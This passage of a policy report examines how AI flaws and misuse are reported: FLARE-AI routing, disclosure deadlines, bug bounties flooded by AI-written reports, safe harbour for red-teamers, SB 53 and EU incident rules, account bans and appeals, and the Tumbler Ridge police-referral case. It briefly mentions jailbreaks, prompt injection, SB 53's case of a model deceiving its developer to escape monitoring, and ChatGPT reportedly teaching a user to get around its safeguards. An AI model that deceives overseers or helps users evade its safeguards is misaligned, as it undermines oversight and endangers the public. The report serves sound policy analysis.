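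FLARE-AI resembles Canada's notice-and-notice system in that it passes on complaints without judging them. Its recipients can repair the fault, however, whereas a Canadian notice goes to the accused subscriber. Both systems depend on persuasion, because FLARE-AI cannot make a company fix anything. FLARE-AI also leaves weaker evidence of complaints. Canadian providers must keep a record for at least six months, but if an AI company ignores a report and the flaw later hurts someone, the reporter may hold the only independent proof that the company knew.

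FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when Zhu and colleagues released it in July 2026. It delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the others, it produced a list of suggested recipients and a file that the reporter had to download and send. Security researchers had tried early versions by filing reports on flaws they had already found, and their comments led to clearer terms and more "unknown" options. Nobody has measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

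If the routing becomes fully active, one false report sent to 12 companies would take up the time of 12 teams. Security researchers also warned the designers that slightly reworded copies of the same report could flood the system, and suggested catching them with software that compares the reports' meaning rather than their exact wording. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a service handling unfixed flaws would attract people who want to exploit them.

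### A deadline before publication

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only while the company is working on a repair. For about three decades, software security researchers have limited this secrecy through coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the company privately, gives it a fixed time to repair the flaw, and then publishes, normally whether or not the repair is ready. The CERT Coordination Center usually allows 45 days, and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90.

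Researchers have applied the same practice to AI. In 2023 a team led by Milad Nasr found a way to make ChatGPT output passages it had memorised from its training data. They told OpenAI on 30 August, waited 90 days, and published at the end of November.

A deadline is harder to apply to a model than to a program, because a repair may only make the model fail less often instead of removing the flaw. If a company cuts a jailbreak's success rate from one in five to one in 500, casual misuse becomes much harder, but someone who uses software to make hundreds of attempts can still get through. Publishing the details would help that person, even though the company met its deadline. Outsiders may also be unable to check the repair, since users of a hosted chatbot often cannot see which version they are using.

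How long to delay publishing a flaw depends on who controls the model. A provider that runs its own chatbot can change it for everyone at once, so it may need less time than a software company whose customers have to install an update. If people have downloaded the model, no delay is long enough to fix every copy, because the developer cannot change the copies they hold.

Flaws that affect several companies are also harder to report, because the finder has to choose one publication date for all of them and each additional company told could leak the flaw. If each company had an independent 2% chance of leaking it before the deadline, telling 12 would carry a risk of about 22%. Telling them all may still be worthwhile, since a company that doesn't know about the flaw cannot protect its users, but the added risk is a reason to tell the companies most likely to be affected first. FLARE-AI reporters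 can state when they plan to publish, which at least lets all the recipients work to the same date.

### Bounties and the flood of reports

Some companies run bug bounties, which pay for each valid report of a flaw. Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products by the time it launched a separate AI programme, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. That programme excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that a model reads). A likely reason is that people can produce endless variations of a jailbreak, so paying for each would cost a lot and teach the company little.

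Anthropic's bounty for defeating its models' safeguards was open only to invited researchers, which keeps the number of participants small but excludes people the company doesn't know. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI has also launched a bounty for reports of abuse and safety risks.

No company has published the share of jailbreak reports that turn out to be invalid. The best figures come from ordinary software, particularly curl, a free program for transferring data. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* that curl has perhaps 30 billion installations, on devices from phones to kitchen equipment.

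curl's bounty began in 2019. It led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. In earlier years more than 15% of reports proved to be real vulnerabilities, so the team read about seven for each one it found. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, or fewer than one in 20. Stenberg blamed reports that AI had written or misled people into writing, and said that debunking them took a serious mental toll. The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to invent flaws.

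Money cannot be the whole explanation. HackerOne, which hosted the bounty, compared curl with other open-source projects that also paid for reports, such as Ruby and Node, and found that their numbers had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Stenberg says he does not know why curl suffered more.

After a month on another platform, curl returned to HackerOne in March 2026 without offering rewards. Junk reports largely stopped, but the total number of reports rose. By the time Stenberg wrote *The pressure*, the team was getting more than one report a day, double the rate of 2025, and their quality was higher than ever. He called this period "high quality chaos". Dropping the bounty may have driven away the worst senders, but AI tools were also improving during those months, so we cannot tell from curl's experience how much each change contributed.

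A report can be wrong about the risk and still be useful. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that an AI scanner produced 45 findings about curl, of which the curl team confirmed five (11%) as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and only one was completely wrong. If only confirmed vulnerabilities counted as valid, 89% of the findings would be invalid, although about nine in ten described a real defect. In September 2026 an Anthropic employee used the company's scanner to find one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl for a long time, and the team confirmed it within hours.

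The number of reports worth reading had become a problem for curl. Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* explains that since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public and only serious ones in private. Over 90% of past submissions had quickly proved to be less than serious. Attackers can now learn of a minor flaw weeks before users get the repaired version, but outsiders can help to assess it. An AI company could similarly ask for public reports of a chatbot that swears and private reports of one that helps people make weapons, although no evidence yet shows how well this would work.

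Larger organisations have had the same trouble. Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software on 1 October 2026 because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The pause does not cover Google's AI bounty. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, has also paused new submissions. Invalid reports can hide valid ones, and *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) describes this happening at Apple.

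Stenberg considered charging people to submit a report but decided against it, because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would put off some people with genuine findings. Google demands proof instead. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes Google as preferring short reports with only a "reproducer" (code or steps that trigger the flaw) and whatever else it needs to confirm the problem.

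Demanding proof could work well for jailbreaks, because a company's software can run a submitted prompt 59 times at little cost before an employee looks at it. A search engine has no comparable way to test who owns a film. Somebody still has to decide whether the answers are harmful, and the company may be tempted to decide in its own favour. Organisers of a 2024 exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference, tried to address this by telling participants what the model was meant to do, requiring statistical evidence of each flaw, and sending disputes to an independent panel.

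### Protecting people who test models

A researcher looking for jailbreaks has to ask a model for things it should refuse, so in the company's logs she looks much like a user who wants to do harm. Providers' terms generally forbid attempts to bypass their safeguards. The film artist Reid Southen lost his Midjourney account more than once while showing that the image generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films.

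In the 2024 paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues reported that some researchers feared losing their accounts or being sued if they tested models or published their findings. They asked companies to offer a research safe harbour to people who test in good faith. Its legal part is a promise not to sue them, and its technical part is a promise not to close their accounts, or to reopen them after a fair appeal.

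The difficult part is deciding who qualifies as a researcher. A company that approves researchers in advance can choose those friendly to it. Under the proposal, independent bodies such as universities would vouch for researchers instead, or researchers would be judged afterwards by whether they followed the disclosure rules. A fraudster could claim to be a researcher, but he would have trouble explaining why he never reported the flaw and why he sent scam messages to real people.

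After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its promise not to sue to academic research on model safety. Bug bounties often include similar promises, but generally only for people who stay within the programme's scope. Longpre and colleagues find that many programmes cover only conventional security flaws. A researcher who reports a jailbreak to a company whose bounty excludes jailbreaks may therefore have no clear protection.

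A promise not to sue also does not restore access that automated checks, such as OpenAI's, have cut off. For a researcher who depends on the model, losing access may matter more than an unlikely lawsuit. Nobody has counted the tests that people give up for fear of a ban. Anonymous reporting would help, but only three of the 12 systems allow it, and a company cannot ask an anonymous sender for missing details.

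A company's promise also binds only the company. Prosecutors can still bring charges, so a researcher should never generate a child abuse image to prove that a model can produce one.

### Incident reports to regulators

Flaw reports are voluntary, but some laws now require AI companies to report incidents that have already happened. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025). Under SB 53's text (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

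The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's internal parameters, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage in a single incident;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
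- a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last can apply before any harm has occurred. A researcher's working jailbreak is not a critical safety incident, however dangerous the answers.

Members of the public can also submit reports through the portal of Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Cal OES must review developers' reports but does not have to review the public's. It keeps the reports confidential and will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027, so there are no figures yet on how many it has received.

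European Union law imposes two separate duties. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their providers must report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days of learning of them. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so the definition is much broader than California's.

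The duty to report serious incidents under Article 73 of the EU AI Act seems to have kept its original start date of August 2026, given in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). But it can have little practical effect until the law treats some systems as high-risk. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the delay affects the chapter that defines these systems and sets their requirements. Article 73 is in a different chapter.

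An outsider's report can matter under all these laws because it may be how the company learns of an incident. If a California developer first discovers a critical safety incident through a stranger's email on 1 March, it has until 16 March to tell the state.

A flaw report may also weaken a company's defence under a newer rule. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems designed to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Orrick explains that the ban also covers other systems if such images are reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. Suppose a researcher uses photographs of consenting colleagues to show a company that its ordinary image generator will make realistic nude images of anyone on request. The company has no duty to reply, but would find it hard to argue later that the images were unforeseeable. The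 ban is only days old, and no court has tested this reading.

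## Reports of people who misuse AI models

A man may suspect that his neighbour is using a chatbot to write romance scam messages without ever having seen the neighbour's account. The chatbot's provider holds the conversations, and its software may have flagged them before the man complains. In copyright, by contrast, a film studio finds an unauthorised copy of its film, and the internet provider usually learns about it from the studio's notice.

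### How a provider finds out

OpenAI's EU transparency report for 2024 describes how the company learns of misuse. Its software checks text and images for signs of harassment, violence and other harms, and employees search for particular abuses such as fraud. Outsiders can report misuse through a web form or the reporting buttons in ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists its sources as detection tools, an enforcement team, "intelligence partners" and open sources. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) adds reports from users for the parts of its chatbot Claude that the act covers.

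Governments can also alert a provider by asking for a user's data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page shows 794 such requests in the first half of 2026, and an earlier OpenAI report shows 309 in the previous six months. The user may be a victim or a witness, and OpenAI does not say how many requests led to a ban. A deployer can also report one of its own customers, but no figures have been found on how often this happens.

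Reports from outsiders seem to account for a small share of what providers act on. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child abuse reports. Software found the material in at least 97% of those cases, mostly by matching uploads with known images. Software is especially good at this task, so outside reports may matter more for fraud or threats.

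The companies' accounts of operations they have stopped suggest the same. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes seven operations and credits an outside lead in one. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more and credits an outside lead in neither. The total of one in nine is a rough figure, because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and doesn't have to reveal every tip.

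The one credited lead came from Meta, which owns Facebook, and concerned a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, who wrote articles and posts for Facebook Pages posing as African news outlets. Meta banned the Pages and OpenAI banned the account. An ordinary reader of those Pages could not have known that ChatGPT had helped write them, and a scam victim who receives a Telegram message cannot tell which model, if any, wrote it.

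A victim does have the message, though. OpenAI's investigators have matched posts on X and Telegram to text that particular accounts had generated. A reporting form could ask for the exact words of a scam message, and the provider could search for them without reading the conversations of everyone the victim suspects. The search would fail if the scammer had rewritten the text. No provider is known to offer such a search to the public.

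Some people who do report hear nothing back, which gives them little reason to report again. In September 2025 the campaign group CCDH posed as a 13-year-old Irish girl and sent OpenAI 20 reports of harmful answers from ChatGPT. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* records one reply in two weeks, which did not identify the report it was answering. These reports were about ChatGPT's answers rather than people misusing it, and OpenAI may have acted on some of them without replying.

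Outsiders can also use reports to attack people. One ChatGPT user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, described a campaign in which operators provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguing on X and then filed thousands of reports against his replies. The user suggested that in other cases the operators had submitted AI-generated screenshots as evidence. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the reports, but X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025. An AI provider can check a reported chat against its logs if it knows which account the chat supposedly came from.

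### From refusal to ban

The mildest response is a refusal by the model. In October 2025 ChatGPT refused to help the same user plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without its help.

OpenAI's system records each account's violations and automatically sends warnings that the user may lose access. If misuse continues, OpenAI can remove the user's access to one service or close the whole account. It can also impose narrower limits, such as stopping a user from sharing conversations by link. It closes accounts for the worst violations, such as uploading child abuse images. According to the 2024 report, employees usually review the individual violations that lead to a closure, and a person considers any appeal.

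This is a form of graduated response, but the report does not say how many violations lead to a closure or how long each one counts. French law sets the periods within which repeat reports count, but a ChatGPT user with an old warning cannot tell whether it still counts.

Anthropic also warns, suspends and bans users. Its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that a banned user must log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form. Individual customers banned for breaking the usage policy can still export their data, so they can keep their past work even if the appeal fails.

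### What the ban figures show

Anthropic publishes the fullest figures in *Platform Security* (2025), its successor *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and that page's January and July 2026 updates.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
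| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The number of accounts Anthropic banned rose almost eightfold in the latest period. The internet provider Cox closed only 32 accounts in about two years, but its customers had household contracts, while anyone can open a chatbot account in minutes. Besides banning people for dangerous misuse, Anthropic bans those who sign up from unsupported countries or break its other terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one reseller network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. The published total does not separate these cases from dangerous misuse, so the reason for the increase is unclear.

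Users appealed only 3.5% of bans in the first half of 2026, and about one appeal in ten succeeded. If every user banned by mistake had appealed and won, there would have been 42,000 mistaken bans, or 0.4% of all bans. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, there would have been about 1.2 million. The true number is probably between the two, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, while some who did nothing wrong will open another account or switch to a competitor instead.

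Even those estimates depend on Anthropic judging appeals correctly. It reviews its own decisions, so it may reject appeals that deserved to succeed. It may also restore some accounts out of leniency. Some of the people who got their accounts back may have been researchers, whose tests look much like abuse.

The success rate of appeals also tripled between the last two periods. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, reviewed appeals more carefully, or banned a different mix of users. Publishing reversals by the reason for the ban and rechecking a random sample of unappealed bans would help separate these explanations. At five minutes each, rechecking 1,000 bans would take about 83 hours, compared with 950,000 hours for all 11.4 million.

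OpenAI's transparency page gives no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. Its EU filings include data on complaints and restrictions, but OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that they cover only users in the EU and can count several actions for one piece of content. The filings also count warnings as suspensions, so OpenAI's "suspensions" are not comparable with Anthropic's bans. No worldwide totals for bans, appeals and reversals are known from other large providers.

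Out-Law News' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the strictest rules of the EU's Digital Services Act, which include publishing transparency reports every six months.

### Article 14 in China

In most countries, companies set out these sanctions in their own terms of service, but China has put them into law. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public there.

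Article 14 has separate rules for illegal content and illegal use. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training the model, and tell the authorities. A provider that finds a user engaging in illegal activities must act in line with the law and its user agreement, for example by warning the user, limiting functions, or suspending or terminating the service. It must also keep records and report to the authorities.

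Article 14 is better described as a list of sanctions from which the provider must choose than as a graduated response. The sanctions run from mild to severe, but the article does not require a provider to start with a warning, and it sets no number of violations or period between steps. A provider could end the service the first time it discovers illegal use. The article also gives the user no hearing, whereas French courts have required stronger checks as the consequences for a subscriber become more serious.

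These duties begin when the provider discovers the illegal use, even without outside notice. Outsiders can help the provider discover it under Article 15, which requires providers to run a convenient complaints channel, publish their procedures and time limits, and tell people the outcome. Under such a rule, CCDH's testers could have expected an answer to each of their 20 reports.

Article 14 sets no minimum level of seriousness for reporting a user to the authorities. Article 4 of the same measures prohibits content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity, so a company that applied the measures strictly might report someone for political writing as well as for fraud. Users who knew this might also avoid lawful political questions. No figures have come to light on how many users Chinese companies have warned, suspended or reported, so it is unclear how they carry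 out these duties in practice.

The measures' definition of providers includes companies that offer a model through a programming interface. A developer and a business that builds an app on its model could therefore both have duties towards the same user, and Article 14 does not specify which should act first.

### Sending a notice through a deployer

Suppose a travel agency's chat assistant runs on an OpenAI model, and a customer uses it to write fake hotel invoices. OpenAI sees the requests and perhaps the customer's safety identifier, but only the agency knows who the customer is.

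OpenAI could send the agency a notice giving the identifier, the time and the kind of violation. The agency would match the identifier to a login, forward the notice, tell OpenAI it had done so and keep a record for a fixed period. Police who wanted the name would ask the agency, with a court order where the law requires one. A film studio in Canada needs such an order to get a subscriber's name. A complaint from a member of the public could take the same route. Neither OpenAI nor the person who complained would learn who the customer was. This procedure adapts the Canadian one. No law is known to require it for AI, and nobody has tested it.

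A forwarded notice would help most when the account holder is innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who steal API keys, the codes that give a business's software access to a model. One politically motivated hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, and another group used a victim's key for about three weeks. The traffic appeared to come from the rightful owners, much as a customer's file-sharing appears to come from the café that provides the wifi. A notice would let the owner cancel the key. An immediate ban would cut off the victim, and the thief could switch to another stolen key.

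Forwarding a notice to the deployer fails if the deployer is part of the crime. In a romance scam that OpenAI uncovered, advertisements directed Indonesian men to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The scammers then moved them to Telegram and pressed them to pay for "tasks". OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one business customer that used its models through the API. A notice to that customer would have gone to the scammers, and the end users of its chatbot were the victims. Fraudulent resellers cause a similar problem because they profit from buyers whom the provider cannot see. A provider can check whether the reported activity stops after a notice and, if it doesn't, treat the deployer as the accused.

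Even an honest deployer can do harm by forwarding a notice too soon. A warned scammer has time to delete messages, move money and tell accomplices. Banks have the same problem when they suspect a customer of money laundering, and many countries forbid them to tell the customer that they have reported it. An AI notice regime would need a similar exception to its forwarding rule, with a time limit so that deployers could not keep accusations secret indefinitely.

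Nobody can forward a notice about a model that runs on the wrongdoer's own computer. The Chinese user's reports mentioned experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of freely downloadable models, though OpenAI could not verify the experiments. A ban may push determined users towards such models, as French warnings may have pushed some people from file-sharing to streaming. In such cases, notices have to go to whoever controls another part of the operation, such as a social network that carries its posts.

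### When a company tells the police

When a provider refers a user to the police, it becomes the sender of a notice that the police have to check. American companies must report child sexual abuse material they find, and OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. OpenAI applied its own threshold for threats of violence.

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for what the company called "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). OpenAI staff reviewed the account and closed it, but did not tell the police. About a dozen employees had reviewed the activity and some wanted to alert Canadian police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a statement by the law firm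 Edelson, which is pressing the company over the case.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar carried out a school shooting in Canada that left eight people dead. OpenAI then contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, as the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. OpenAI said Van Rootselaar's account had not met its threshold for a referral, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*.

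Edelson quotes OpenAI's policy as requiring "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The attack came more than seven months after the ban. A rule that requires imminent danger can exclude someone who is serious about violence but has not decided when to act.

On 26 February O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister after a meeting with him and three other ministers. She said the company had changed its referral rules over the previous months, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. It could now refer a user even if they had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new rules, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

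O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, regular reviews of the thresholds that OpenAI's software uses, and better detection of banned users who return. OpenAI already had a system for finding such users, but the company discovered only after the attacker's name became public that Van Rootselaar had returned to ChatGPT with a second account. The ban may have shown the attacker that OpenAI was watching, but it alerted nobody in Tumbler Ridge who could have intervened.

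A low threshold can also do harm. Edelson reports that OpenAI argued that referring users too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers turned up unannounced. OpenAI was defending its own decision, but the objection is reasonable because planned attacks are rare and violent talk is common. Suppose software flagged 10,000 accounts, and five of the users would go on to attack someone. If reviewers recognised four of the five and wrongly suspected 2% of the rest, they would refer 204 people, of whom 200 were harmless, and still miss one attacker. These figures are invented, but careful reviewers would face the same difficulty whenever attackers made up a similarly small share of flagged users.

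These mistakes would do less harm if the police began with a phone call or a check of their own records. Police may also know about earlier incidents or access to guns, which an AI company cannot see. But people who expect a chatbot to report them may stop talking to it about violent thoughts, and then it could not direct them to help. Nobody has measured how often either happens, and nobody knows whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack.

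British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, and the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that the company had refused to share the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). An American journalist then published some of the conversations. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that they showed ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards.

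Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). In October the province's privacy commissioner said OpenAI was challenging an order to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

O'Leary's letter also promised transparency about OpenAI's reports to law enforcement. The company's transparency page for the first half of 2026 shows how often governments asked for users' data, but not how many users OpenAI referred to the police over threats of violence.

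## Which response suits which kind of report

An AI company may receive reports of fake nude images, jailbreaks and users who threaten violence. Copyright notice regimes have used forwarding, removal and strikes, but no study has compared these three responses on AI reports. The comparison below is therefore this report's own reasoning. It uses copyright evidence where there is any and invented numbers, marked as such, where there is none.

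### Proposals for AI

*Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (Zhang, 2024) makes the main case against borrowing notice and takedown from copyright. Zhang argues that takedown suits copyright because infringement happens in public, notices can include concrete evidence, and removal is easy. A chatbot's answer, however, usually reaches one person, users disagree about what makes an answer objectionable, and changing a model's output can mean retraining it. Zhang would keep reporting systems voluntary, since companies already compete on the quality of their output.

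These reasons apply to some AI reports much better than to others. They fit a complaint that a chatbot gave one user a slanted account of a war, but not a report of a fake nude of a pupil on a social network, which anyone can see and the network can delete in seconds. Competition also does little for the pupil, who was never a customer of the tool that made the image and so cannot switch to a rival. Zhang accepts that lawmakers might still ban some content, including deepfakes.

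Bassini and Palumbo take nearly the opposite view in Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026). They would extend the EU's Digital Services Act to generative AI. Companies would have to handle notices, work with trusted flaggers and assess risks, and would get the Act's liability shield in return. They admit the fit is awkward, because a chatbot does not just store what its users supply. A shield that lasts until somebody complains is tolerable when the victim can see the material. But if a chatbot falsely calls a man a fraudster in a stranger's private conversation, he will probably never know to complain, and the company will keep its protection.

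US defamation law may already give complaints about such statements some force. In *Large Libel Models*, Volokh tentatively argues that a company could be liable if it refused to act after someone notified it of a specific false statement.

Angelopoulos and Smet come closest to matching responses to wrongs, although they wrote about hosts, before chatbots were common. They rank responses by how far each intrudes on hosts and users, but their two criteria, how grave the wrong is and how easily it can be verified, don't determine how sure a company should be before it acts. Hiding one picture for a day surely requires less certainty than closing a firm's account, even if the two reports are equally credible and the alleged wrongs equally grave.

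### When to act before checking

Suppose a report has a probability p of being true. If it is true, acting on it prevents harm H. If it is false, acting on it causes harm C. A company that acts at once does expected harm of (1 − p) × C, and a company that does nothing allows expected harm of p × H. Acting is therefore better when

p × H > (1 − p) × C.

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (H + C) > C, so the company should act when

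p > C / (C + H).

Posner (1986), in the US appeals court ruling *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, used the same comparison to decide when a judge should grant an injunction before a trial. The judge, like an AI company with a new report, has to act on incomplete evidence and choose the less harmful mistake. Posner offered the formula as an aid to thinking, not a new legal standard, and accepted that judges usually cannot put numbers on the harms. He also counted only harm that a later judgment could not repair, so by his approach C is small whenever the company can undo its mistake.

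Doctors face a similar choice. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's method for finding the probability of disease at which treating and not treating a patient are equally good. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two contrasting examples. A doctor may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but will want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

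A report of an intimate image resembles the malaria case. On an invented scale, let H be 1,000, because people save and repost the image while it stays up. Let C be 50, for what someone who posted a lawful picture loses before an appeal restores it. The threshold is 50/1,050, or just under 5%, so a platform should remove the image first even if it thinks the report is probably false.

The low threshold depends on people being able to appeal removals. If a human model could never get her lawful paid work restored, C might be 500, and the threshold would rise to 33%. The US Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove content but not to offer an appeal, so it leaves C higher than it needs to be.

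Now suppose a stranger reports that someone at a travel agency is using its AI account to write fake hotel invoices. Let H be 20, and let C be 400 because closing the account would shut down the agency's chat assistant and lose it bookings. The threshold is 400/420, or about 95%. Reviewers judged roughly 6% of requests through YouTube's open copyright form to be abusive. If the same share of reports here were false, an average report would have a 94% chance of being true, just below the threshold. A stranger's accusation about private conduct is probably less reliable than that.

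The values are invented, but only the ratio of C to H affects the threshold. H is 20 times C in the first case, and C is 20 times H in the second. Halving the agency's estimated loss lowers the threshold to 91%, which the average report would pass, so anyone who sets a threshold should test it with several plausible values.

Companies that let software act alone often use a different kind of standard. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022), a paper on content moderation, suggests that automated decisions should be at least as precise as those of human moderators, where precision is the share of flagged items that are really harmful. That is a sensible minimum, but it ignores how much harm a mistake does. If human moderators were right 90% of the time, software that met this standard would close the travel agency's account too readily. It would also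 leave intimate images up when an 80% chance that they were harmful was more than enough to justify hiding them.

The formula also fits the behaviour of copyright hosts. For a US host, C is close to zero, so the threshold is too, and the host removes nearly everything. For a Canadian host, H is close to zero, so the threshold is close to 100%, and the host leaves the film up. Both hosts may be calculating correctly, but they count only their own gains and losses, not those of the victim or the accused user. Lawmakers who want a different result have to change what the company stands to lose.

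### Adding a review

A company can also check the report before deciding. Let R be the cost of a review, and let d be the share of H that happens while the review is under way. If the reviewer always gets the answer right, a review has an expected cost of R + p × d × H. Checking first is better than acting at once when

p < (C − R) / (C + d × H),

and better than ignoring the report when

p > R / ((1 − d) × H).

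Suppose that R is 2 in both cases and that half the harm happens during the review.

| Report | Set aside if p is below | Review first if p is between | Act at once if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate image (H = 1,000, C = 50) | 0.4% | 0.4% and 9% | 9% |
| Business account (H = 20, C = 400) | 20% | 20% and 97% | 97% |

The thresholds for acting at once are now slightly higher because the alternative is a review rather than doing nothing. A platform should still hide almost any plausible intimate image before checking it, while a provider should review almost any plausible report about the agency.

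A faster review changes the first answer. If a moderator could review the image within two hours and only 5% of the harm happened in that time, checking before removal would be better unless the report had at least a 48% chance of being true. A platform with enough trained staff could protect both sides better than one that removes images automatically, although few small platforms could afford to work that fast.

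Medicine has the same three ranges. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2015) explains that a doctor should do nothing when disease is very unlikely, order a test in the middle range, and treat without testing when disease is very likely. The model also includes the harm that the test itself does. A prostate biopsy, for example, can cause bleeding and infection. Reading a user's private conversations to check a stranger's accusation also does harm, which belongs in R along with the moderator's wages. A provider can reduce this harm by having software search the logs for the exact words in the report before anyone reads a whole chat.

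Tsalatsanis and colleagues add that regret affects these decisions. People who mostly fear failing to act will act on weaker evidence than the numbers justify, while those who mostly fear acting wrongly will wait too long. OpenAI set new rules for police referrals in the months around the Tumbler Ridge shooting, when the consequences of not acting were hard to ignore. A company would do better to set its thresholds in advance, publish them, and revise them on a fixed schedule as well as after disasters.

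### Can three notices replace a check?

Strikes might seem to make a review unnecessary, because three false notices about one person look far less likely than one. If 6% of notices are false and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are false is 0.06 × 0.06 × 0.06, or about 2 in 10,000.

But the errors often share a cause. One vindictive neighbour may send all three notices, or all three may blame an account holder for what a flatmate did on a shared account. If the first notice is false for such a reason, the second and third will be too, and the chance that all three are false stays near 6%.

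The truth probably lies between these extremes. Suppose that 1% of users have a persistent accuser or a fault of this kind, and independent errors make up the rest of the 6%. All three notices would then be false about 1% of the time, nearly 50 times as often as in the independent case, and almost all of the increase would come from the persistent errors.

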